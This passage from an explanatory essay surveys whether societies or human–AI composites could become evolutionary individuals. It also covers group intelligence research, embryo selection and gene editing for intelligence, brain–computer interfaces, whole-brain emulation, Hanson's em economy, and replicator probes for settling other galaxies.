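Human specialisation also developed differently from specialisation in biology. In animal bodies and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between members that breed and members that don't. No human society has developed that division, even with a billion members. Carmel replies, following the biologist Eva Jablonka, that a society can become more integrated because its members change their behaviour, without some societies having to outbreed others.

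He predicts that as societies become more complex, they will control their members more, meet more of their members' basic needs, win a larger share of disputes with individuals, and have populations that depend less on climate. Researchers could check these predictions by, for instance, counting new regulations each year or the outcomes of trials. But a state that simply became richer and better organised would probably pass all four tests, so passing them would be weak evidence that it was turning into an organism.

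### Growth without offspring

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that Carmel's criteria miss the most important condition, which is that the society itself reproduces. A society whose members can't live apart doesn't necessarily reproduce, just as liver cells can't live apart but livers don't reproduce. Reproduction matters because natural selection builds complex adaptations out of units that leave offspring resembling themselves.

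He relies on a distinction that the biologist Daniel McShea applies to societies, between reproducing and only growing or persisting. One coral can outdo another by growing faster, and one microbe can outdo another by surviving longer inside a protective cyst, without either having to reproduce. Reproduction does more than growth or persistence because it tests many variants at once and multiplies the better ones. Societies mostly grow or persist, as when an empire gets larger by absorbing its neighbours but has no descendants.

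Even when societies found new ones, they do it slowly. If every state produced a daughter state every 200 years, the 5,800 years since the first city-states would amount to 29 generations. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through that many in less than 15 hours. McShea admits that his judgement is impressionistic, since nobody has measured how often societies reproduce, grow and die.

McShea has other doubts. People belong to many overlapping groups, such as a company, a church and a nation, so no single whole contains them as a body contains its cells. Carmel accepts this difference. People can also change occupation, whereas specialised cells mostly can't change function. And the parts of a larger individual tend to become simpler over time, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes, but there is little sign that people are doing so.

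Nejad Kourki also questions the prediction about control. He cites the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, became complex with less rule from above.

The objection about reproduction seems to rule out calling modern states evolutionary individuals, but they can still be important. A society of a billion specialists can do things that no tribe could. It does them through what its members learn and teach, so it counts as human culture on a larger scale rather than a rival to it.

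### Bands that reproduced by splitting

Small groups of foragers are harder to dismiss, because they leave something like offspring when they split. Andersson and Czárán used simulation to test a hypothesis in which each half of a divided community inherits the parent's mix of traditions. They argue that this inheritance turned early human communities' ways of life into new units of selection, which they call socionts. A sociont is a set of linked practices, such as finding large carcasses, keeping other animals away and breaking the bones for marrow. Andersson and Czárán describe the people who carry out these practices as the sociont's partners rather than its parts, and say that the people and the sociont can't do without each other.

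In the simulation, communities with more linked practices got more meat from carcasses, so they grew and split sooner. But longer chains of practices were easier to break, because the young might not learn every practice before the community split. Communities with four linked practices lost almost nothing when they divided. With five, the losses cut their reproduction rate by about 5%. With six, the cut was about 20%, which cancelled the benefit of the extra meat, so complexity stalled at around five practices.

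Andersson and Czárán then let communities develop practices that helped their members learn. These practices produced no food and took effort, yet they spread because they kept the food-producing practices from being lost. Losses stayed close to zero and complexity kept rising. This matters because a true individual should have adaptations that serve its own reproduction, and the ways of life had acquired one. When inherited mental ability could also vary, it rose along with the practices that made use of it.

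The model keeps communities strictly apart, though, whereas real foragers and their ideas move between groups. Andersson and Czárán point out that models of the first cells still work with moderate mixing. Nejad Kourki finds it unclear what the unit is, because forager bands exchange members too freely to be separate units, and the people who share a language are too loosely organised to act as one. He also thinks a set of traditions looks more like a trait than an individual.

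If socionts existed, they probably helped cause human intelligence. Andersson and Czárán propose that socionts originated at least two million years ago, long before clear evidence of faithful copying, and that the need to maintain complicated ways of life favoured better brains. Individuals would then have already merged into larger wholes once in human history, with enormous consequences. But the evidence is thin. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a collection of research on such proposals, calls the field "still largely speculative".

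### How outside conditions can create a new individual

Any account of how a collection becomes a new individual has to explain how it starts to reproduce as a whole. Reproduction is complicated enough that natural selection should have shaped it, but selection can't act on collections until they reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the surroundings can supply the missing means of reproduction, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

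He imagines microbes in a pond where oxygen is scarce below the surface. Cells that cling to a reed can grow into a floating mat in the air-rich water at the top. The reeds stand apart, so the mats stay separate. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another can drift over and start a new one on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, mostly because of the reeds, although the cells have no ability to form an organism. Cells that build longer-lasting mats do better over time, and eventually the mats may evolve a life cycle that no longer needs the reeds.

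Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal amounts of both into each of 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the communities in 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. The green strain grew faster, and when they chose the surviving communities at random, it had taken over every one after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities instead, both strains survived.

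Selection from outside can therefore hold two partners together even when one would otherwise drive out the other. The bacteria hadn't become an individual, because the mixture depended on the researchers. Rainey expects the strains would evolve to keep the balance themselves with enough time, but the experiment didn't run long enough to test this.

### Rainey's three routes to a human–AI individual

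Laws, schools and companies could play the part of the reeds for people and AI. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) raise the possibility that growing dependence between people and AI could produce a new kind of individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they point to. AI already affects which partners people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access. People train AI systems that then influence people's behaviour. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it.

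These are good reasons to expect AI to affect human evolution, but people already depend on cooked food and electricity without forming an individual with either. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out what else forming an individual would require and distinguishes three routes.

| Route | What reproduces | Does the human–AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI that changes selection on people | People only | No |
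| AI lineages that replicate and form partnerships with people | People and AI, separately at first | Yes, once their reproduction is reliably linked |
| AI inherited as part of human development | Each person together with an AI | Yes, if children's AI derives from their parents' |

Lasting AI is closest to what exists now. Developers retrain and update a large language model, which keeps its improvements without having offspring. If the model influences how people communicate and make decisions, it may lead some people to have more children and others to have fewer. In an extreme case, a society might let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, and selection would then favour people who worked well with it. But only the people would reproduce, so there would be no lineage of human-AI composites for selection to improve.

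Replicating AI would have its own lineages, like the populations that might evolve outside human control, but it would become tied to people instead of competing with them. This union would resemble the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell. It would carry the same risk of conflict, because an AI lineage could gain by copying itself in ways that harm its human partners. Biological partners often limit such conflict by punishing cheats or choosing whom to associate with, and people and AI would need something similar.

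A society could make AI inheritable just by giving each child an AI derived from the ones their parents used, containing some of what those AIs had learned. A person and an AI would then have descendants as a pair, without any change to human genes or any AI that copies itself. Parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and family data, which Rainey regards as elements of such a system.

How far selection could change these pairs depends on how much of their character survives the handover:

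change in the average per generation = parents' advantage × share of it inherited

Suppose that human-AI pairs who leave children score 10 points above average on a trait that depends on both partners. If their children's pairs inherit 40% of that advantage, the population's average rises by 4 points in a generation. If they inherit only 5%, it rises by half a point. The lower figure seems more realistic at present. AI companies replace their leading models at least once a year, or 25 or more times in a human generation, and millions of unrelated people use the same model. A child's AI would therefore resemble the neighbours' AIs about as much as the parents'. Inherited memories and settings could preserve some differences between families, but engineers would still change the AI much faster than selection changed the pairs.

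Companies could get around the slow pace of human generations. They vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, training and ways of making decisions were held in AI that someone could copy to a new place. The copy would recruit new people and run the new company much like the old one. Markets could then favour the companies that left the most successful copies, along with employees who followed the AI's routines. This is the best answer so far to the objection that societies don't reproduce, since software can be copied in hours. But restaurant chains have long copied their methods from one site to another, and head office decides where to open. Copied companies would be under similar human control until nobody could stop a successful one from spreading.

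Rainey's claims have become more cautious. In 2023 he argued that some human–AI transitions could happen soon, perhaps without anyone intending them. He now calls the analysis speculative, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the later work sets out conditions for recognising a transition but does not predict one.

### A new individual that still looks like a tool

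Biologists usually look for a new individual where separate organisms come together. Rainey is interested in what he calls autogenic transitions, in which a lineage produces the new part itself. Most things that lineages produce never become separate partners. A duplicated gene remains part of the cell, and a dam remains part of the beaver's surroundings. Transmissible cancers are an exception. Each began in the body of a single dog, Tasmanian devil or shellfish, and now spreads from animal to animal and evolves as its own lineage. These cancers harm their hosts, but Rainey suggests that a lineage that arose this way could instead become part of how its host reproduces.

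AI would be hard to recognise in that role because people made it and are used to giving it orders. The device could look and work as it did before on the day it became part of a new individual. The change would be in the rule that determines which AI a child or a new company receives. Someone watching the technology could easily miss that, especially if the rule was introduced for an ordinary reason such as convenience or education.

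A mistake about this could have serious consequences, because the partner that starts a merger doesn't necessarily end up in control. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, necessary but subordinate. Selection on the composite would favour whatever arrangement reproduced best, regardless of which partner had built the other. Hochberg is less worried, and says that many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the resulting forms of life, but it is little reassurance to parts that have desires of their own, as people do.

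### Evolving together and thinking together

A new evolutionary individual wouldn't necessarily be intelligent. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, therefore distinguishes evolutionary individuals, which are units on which selection acts, from cognitive individuals, whose parts maintain and revise a shared understanding of events. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. A person and an AI could form a cognitive individual without ever having descendants together.

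Shi describes five levels of integration between a person and an AI. At the first, the person can stop using the AI without having to reorganise how they think. At the second, the AI organises information, but the person keeps the goals and makes the judgements. At the third, the person and the AI regularly influence each other's next step. At the fourth, they share a history that affects what both do later. At the fifth, which Shi lists as "Not established", they jointly maintain memories that either can revise and that guide many kinds of thought. A navigation app can be indispensable and still be near the bottom, because its user's mind works much as before.

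The highest level could be tested. If a person's recollection of an event changed the AI's record, and that record later changed what the person remembered or inferred about quite different matters, that would be evidence of shared thought. Heavy use of the AI would not be enough. Shi also requires the shared memories to be integrated with human goals and values. This requirement makes sense as a standard for designing AI, but it could exclude a composite in which the AI set the goals, the outcome that worries Rainey.

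### General collective intelligence

A group of people might also think as one without being an evolutionary individual. General collective intelligence, or GCI, is a proposed software platform that would organise people into a single problem-solver far more capable than any of them. *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?*, an unreviewed forum post, claims that GCI would become more important than human intelligence. It argues that people can already store and trade value in abstract form. GCI would supposedly repeat that step at a higher level by letting people store and reuse methods of cooperation. On this view, a method of cooperation that improved mobile phones could also help gardeners, because all cooperation is the same task at some level of abstraction.

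In *The Case for General Collective Intelligence Rather than Artificial General Intelligence*, Andy E. Williams, the proposal's main advocate, ranks general collective intelligence (GCI) above AI that can redesign itself. People have described such AI as humanity's last invention, much as Good did. Advocates of GCI also argue that people may not be able to make this AI safe without GCI.

The weak point in the argument is the step from sharing methods to an exponential increase in ability. Science, markets and the internet already let people reuse one another's methods, and the argument doesn't establish that another layer of abstraction would multiply the gains instead of adding to them. Williams himself calls the platform hypothetical in *Turning the Cacophony of the Internet's Tower of Babel*. Advocates have proposed an experiment to test whether it could raise a group's problem-solving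 ability, but they cite no results.

### Measured group intelligence

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on small groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in performance between groups, much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns speaking.

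Bates and Gupta (2017) challenged this in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference. A much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and concluded that how groups worked together mattered more than the skill of their members. Woolley co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check, but its size makes it the stronger evidence that the factor exists. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro also ask whether such a factor predicts how well groups do on later problems and in their studies.

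These findings fall far short of the claim for GCI. The factor ranks groups against other groups, so a group can score near the top and still do worse than its best member would alone. The groups in the 2021 analysis averaged about four people, whereas GCI is supposed to join very large numbers of people. No group in these experiments used anything like the proposed platform.

Adding people doesn't close the gap by itself. Suppose that n people each estimate a quantity, that their typical errors are the same size, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ because they share information and habits of thought. Then:

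error of the group's average ÷ error of one person = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.1, four people reduce the error to about 57% of one person's, while a million reduce it only to about 32%, and no larger crowd can do noticeably better. Williams starts from a similar observation, that more opinions don't necessarily combine into a more intelligent one. GCI would therefore have to improve how people reason together. A useful way to test this would be to give the same hard problems to groups using the platform and to equally large groups organised in ordinary ways, then check whether the platform's advantage keeps growing as more people join.

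## Redesigned human brains and copied minds

Researchers are working on ways to change the human mind by choosing or rewriting the genes a child starts with, connecting brains to computers, and copying a brain into software.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. Clinics already test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence is harder to test for because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on it. A polygenic score adds up these effects to predict part of how far a person will differ from the average. Parents who chose the embryo with the highest score could expect this advantage over a random choice:

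expected gain = expected best of N, in standard deviations × spread that the score predicts among siblings

The standard deviation measures spread, and for IQ it is 15 points across the population. The best of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average. But the relevant spread is much less than 15 points, because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population and the score captures only part of what makes people differ:

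spread predicted among siblings = 15 × √(share of IQ variation that the score explains ÷ 2)

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered what a good future test might achieve. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points, simulated 10 million couples and found that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points. By the second formula, the spread would be that large only if the score explained half of all variation in IQ.

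Real scores fell far short of that. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 points on average, or about 2.5 with five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

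Scores have since improved. A recent commercial score explains about 16% of the variation in a short reasoning test among unrelated people, and the equivalent of about 13% among siblings. That implies a gain of nearly 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, or about 7 after correcting for the test's inaccuracy. The developers keep their method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result. The sibling figure matters because some scores partly reflect family circumstances, which are the same for every embryo a couple has. Emily Merchant points out in a UC Davis article that a score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

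| Embryos | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain with the 2019 score (spread 2.2) | Gain with the recent score (spread 3.8) | Gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (spread 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 |

Sceptics and enthusiasts largely agree on the IQ gain from selecting among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6 points and treats that as the most this kind of polygenic score could achieve. It adds that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. *How to Make Superbabies*, which advocates far larger changes, also estimates a gain of about 6 points and concludes that adding more embryos won't produce exceptional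 children.

Actual gains would be smaller, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, estimated that these losses reduced the gain for real patients to less than one IQ point. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents choosing from ten embryos with a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. On generous assumptions, their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125. About one child in four would still be below the population average.

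A small average gain can have a larger effect at the extremes. If a whole generation gained 6 points and its spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise roughly 3.5-fold, from about 0.13% to 0.47%. That could matter for science. But almost everyone would have to use IVF, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than about 10% of Americans ever would. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, the embryo screening isn't standard care and professional societies warn that it isn't ready. Live Science (2026) reports that the UK, Germany and France have banned it, though with loopholes.

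### The limit set by generations

A child selected as an embryo today won't be doing research for at least twenty years. If every couple's children gained 6 IQ points and a generation took 30 years, gaining 30 points would take 150 years. Gains also shrink when selected and unselected people have children together, because the child inherits, on average, only about half of the selected parent's advantage. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected significant but probably not drastic effects within 50 years, and large ones only over several generations.

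They also described a way to avoid the wait, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Each round might take six months or less. If every round gained 6 points, ten rounds would add 60 points in five years, before anyone was born. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, suggested in its *New Paper* (2013) that, apart from brain emulation, this might be the only way to raise human intelligence enough to change the prospects for safe AI.

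The sum of 60 points is optimistic because selection uses up the variation among the original donors, and a score fitted to living people may fail for combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if this worked, the children would still need to grow up and go to school.

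### Rewriting genes

Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He was trying to change a single gene to match a natural variant that protects against HIV, but he didn't reproduce the variant exactly.

Editing for intelligence would be much harder. A polygenic score can predict intelligence without identifying its causes, because the variants it counts are often inherited together with nearby variants that affect intelligence. Editing a variant that is only a marker would do nothing. Suppose each useful edit adds 0.2 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points needs 75 edits. If only a third of the chosen variants affect intelligence, the gain is 5 points. If each edit also has a 1% chance of causing damage elsewhere in the genome, the chance that all 75 avoid such damage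 is only 47%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate real problems. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* lists the main limits on editing as uncertainty about which genetic variants are causal, damage at unintended sites and the small number of edits possible at once. The last limit remains. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo tests, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites together "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial reason to favour embryo selection over editing, but his view fits the technical difficulties.

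### Connecting brains to computers

Brain–computer interfaces can work in people who are already alive. They use electrodes to read signals from the brain or send signals into it, and surgeons have implanted them mainly in people who are paralysed. In June 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an implant had turned a man's attempts to speak into synthetic speech almost instantly. He could stress words or raise his pitch to ask a question, though listeners recognised only about 60% of his words. Two months later Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

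Results like these can transform the life of someone who can't speak. But the devices restore an ability most people have, and with lower accuracy. They made it easier for users to express sentences they could already think.

Faster connections might not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in 2025, that people take in about a billion bits of information per second through their senses but act on only about ten. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.) They reached the lower figure by studying tasks such as typing, speaking and solving puzzles. If that figure is right, the brain limits people more than fingers or keyboards do. For example, someone who types 40 words a minute and takes an hour to write 600 words spends only 15 minutes typing, so a perfect interface could save at most a quarter of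 the time.

That doesn't rule out a device that does part of the thinking. An implant might let someone hold twenty ideas in mind at once, or pass an idea to another person without words. Electrical stimulation has improved memory in some experiments with epilepsy patients, but it strengthened an ability they had rather than adding a new one. Passing ideas directly is harder, because two people's neurons don't represent an idea in the same pattern. A device would have to translate between the patterns, as language does. An implant also requires brain surgery, and its main advantage for a healthy person is speed until it can do more than a desktop computer.

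### Copying a brain into software

Whole-brain emulation would go much further, by reproducing a particular brain in software closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which can match a brain's behaviour without reproducing the causes inside it. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a part of the writer's childhood that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there wasn't one.

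The first step in copying a mind is to scan the brain. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. The images show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, but little about the molecules in them. A newer method makes the tissue swell until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it can also label particular proteins.

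In the reconstruction step, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram. Researchers have completed several for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

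Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal to have its neural wiring mapped, to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 86 billion of a human $8.6 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although new methods can compress such data by up to 128 times.

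Modelling turns the wiring diagram into a simulation by representing each neuron with a set of equations. These may simply add up incoming signals and make the neuron fire at a threshold, or they may track the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. The wiring diagram doesn't determine all the numbers in the equations, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. Researchers have reached about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*, but usually too slowly to catch every signal. Even so, models based on the fly connectome have predicted how feeding and grooming circuits respond, which is the best evidence so far that wiring can reveal function.

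The last step is running the model, where memory and communication are bigger obstacles than calculating speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while one of the best processors available in 2025 had 0.288 terabytes. If a human neuron needed no more memory than a mouse neuron, a human brain would need about 4,500 to 9,000 such processors, and they would have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up.

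### Which biological details matter

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, but wiring alone may not be enough. The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, yet forty years later models of the worm reproduce only particular behaviours. Many neurons respond to chemicals that spread through the tissue, such as hormones and neuromodulators. These chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring, but most models leave them out. Glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, may also matter, and so may direct electrical contacts between neurons and the states of individual proteins.

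Most of this detail may be unnecessary, because brains keep working through small changes in temperature, doses of drugs and the deaths of individual cells. A mind that depended on the exact position of every molecule would be much more fragile. The fly models also made correct predictions with very simple neurons. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed behaviours, so those successes are weak evidence that a model would preserve a person's memories or judgement.

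Learning is a harder test for an emulation because it changes the strength of synapses and sometimes creates or removes them. The emulation has to reproduce the rules that govern these changes as well as the brain's state at death. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, which is too short to check whether a model would still learn like the original after ten years. Every early test could miss a small error in those rules, and its effects could then accumulate.

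Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling these questions in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can record activity, disturb individual neurons and map the wiring in the same animal. Researchers could then remove one kind of detail at a time from the model and see which predictions fail. Applying the results to people would still require extrapolating, because recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain may be physically impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

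### An economy of copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson explores what would follow if emulation worked in *The Age of Em*, a book from 2016. In today's economy, factories can make machines much faster than families can raise and educate workers. Suppose that output follows a standard economic formula:

output = machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

Ten times as many machines with the same workers gives only about 2.2 times the output, while ten times as many of both gives ten times the output. If employers can copy a trained worker onto new hardware, they can add workers by building more hardware, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build more factories and computers. Hanson guesses, partly from the pattern of earlier changes in economic growth, that such an economy might double about once a month.

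Copying would also change how people invest in skills. A company could spend ten years training one outstanding engineer and then run 100,000 copies. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. He also expects wages to collapse. If a job pays $50,000 a year and a willing copy costs $10,000 a year to run, employers will keep adding copies until pay falls towards $10,000. Total output would rise sharply, but most workers would earn little more than what it costs to run them, and ordinary humans would have to live on investments or support from others.

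Emulations would speed up growth only once running a copy cost less than hiring a person. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 4,500 to 9,000 processors needed for one emulation would cost $180 million to $360 million, so the first copies would be scientific projects rather than a new workforce. If copies became cheap enough to replace workers, land, energy and raw materials could then limit growth, since copying workers doesn't create more of them. Hanson also assumes that emulation arrives before AI that can do most human jobs. If AI comes first, copyable workers will already exist, and emulation will add much less to growth.

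### What the next mind inherits

Embryo selection and gene editing would change which genes children receive, but parents would still pass them on as DNA, and every child would still be born knowing nothing. Smarter people could make discoveries faster, and a large enough increase in ability might remove some limit on thought, as an earlier cognitive change seems to have done for human ancestors. Nobody knows where such a limit lies, and there is no reason to expect a gain of 6 points to remove one. Brain–computer interfaces would help people share knowledge faster, mostly in forms that culture already uses.

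Emulation is different because a copied mind, like a copied AI model, would keep the original's know-how. This would give minds a new inheritance system, in which expertise could survive the expert's death. But two copies that spent a year learning different things would have no obvious way to merge their memories, because each brain would have changed in its own way. They would have to teach each other by talking, as people do.

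The new system would also need emulations that can learn. An emulation that couldn't form new lasting memories would be more like a recording of an expert. Others could consult it many times, but it would never learn anything new. People would still have to make the next discovery and scan the next brain.

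## Space settlement and changes that become permanent

Copied minds and faster research would change what a civilisation can do. A change can also matter more because it reaches more places or lasts longer, even if its effect in any one place and year is modest. In the significance, persistence and contingency framework, spreading raises a change's significance and lasting longer raises its persistence. A custom that adds 1 unit of value a year on one planet and dies out after 1,000 years adds 1,000 units in total. If it reached a million planets and lasted a million years on each, at the same yearly value per planet, it would add a trillion units.

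### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how people might send self-replicating machines to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens in such a large and old universe. They assumed that people would eventually be able to do anything that nature already does, and that machines could take over any task.

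The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses the material there to build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. The paper takes an older 500-tonne design as an upper limit but settles on 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can already grow into an oak, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns.

The energy comes from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made by taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power goes into launching material into space, and making that material into working mirrors takes five years. Each batch of mirrors then powers more mining, so the rate of mining grows exponentially. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

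Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies. Hopping from star to star would take longer, and the expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of reach in the meantime. A probe needs no more launch energy to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, because it can simply coast for longer. Each probe carries a rocket to slow down on arrival. Fuel makes up most of the launch mass because the rocket also has to slow down the fuel it hasn't burned yet.

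| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would take between about 940 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

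Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the most vulnerable. To stop from half the speed of light, the fission probe has to use up nearly all its mass, including its engine, leaving only about a millionth. If its exhaust were 20% slower than they assume, the starting mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 1,000 tonnes. The swarm would then need about 14 hours instead of 30 minutes, which is still a trivial delay.

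Dust is a bigger problem. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, and the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of such specks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion.

The result depends even more on automation. Cheap energy wouldn't help without a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and nobody has built one.

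We see no sign of other civilisations, which is also some evidence that the design would not work. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, as some of the hard-steps calculations suggest, or it may stay hidden. But there may also be an obstacle that nobody has noticed. Armstrong and Sandberg find that less likely because it would have to stop every species that tried, but a physical limit would stop them all.

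### Settlement as a product of intelligence

The closest precedent is life's move onto land. Plants began to spread across the continents roughly 470 million years ago, using the genetic code, cells and photosynthesis that their ancestors already had. The move gave life no new way of passing on information, yet land plants now make up most of the mass of living things. The move also led to adaptations such as wood, seeds and wings, because dry land favoured traits that were useless in water.

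Space settlement might produce less novelty than the spread of plants onto land. Plants adapted to land over many generations, whereas engineers would have to solve most of a probe's problems before launch. Hanson has argued that settlers who moved in short hops would evolve towards expanding as fast as possible and leaving nothing for later. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches would allow little such evolution, because as few as two steps might separate the original civilisation from its most distant colony.

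The replicators also need AI and automation that don't exist yet, so settlement would depend on some of the other candidates and come after them. Like the printing press, and unlike a machine that improves its own successors, settlement would carry an existing channel of inheritance to new places. That channel would be human culture, or a machine lineage if machines sent the probes. Distant colonies might later develop new ways of adapting, but those would be separate changes. Settlement could still have a larger total effect than anything people have done on Earth, just as farming had a larger effect than the first stone tools without rivaling intelligence.

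Spreading through space can also make a civilisation last longer, since no single supernova could destroy colonies in many galaxies. The philosopher Christian Tarsney cautions in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that settlement protects best against local dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Those are arguably minor compared with engineered diseases, nuclear war and hostile AI, and distance may offer little protection against these larger threats.

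### What a small yearly risk does to duration

A simple way to test a claim of permanence is to ask how likely something is to undo the change each year. If that chance, h, stays constant, then:

chance that the change is still in place after t years = (1 − h)^t ≈ e^(−ht)

expected duration = 1/h years

| Yearly chance of reversal | Expected duration | Still in place after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
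|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | Practically never |
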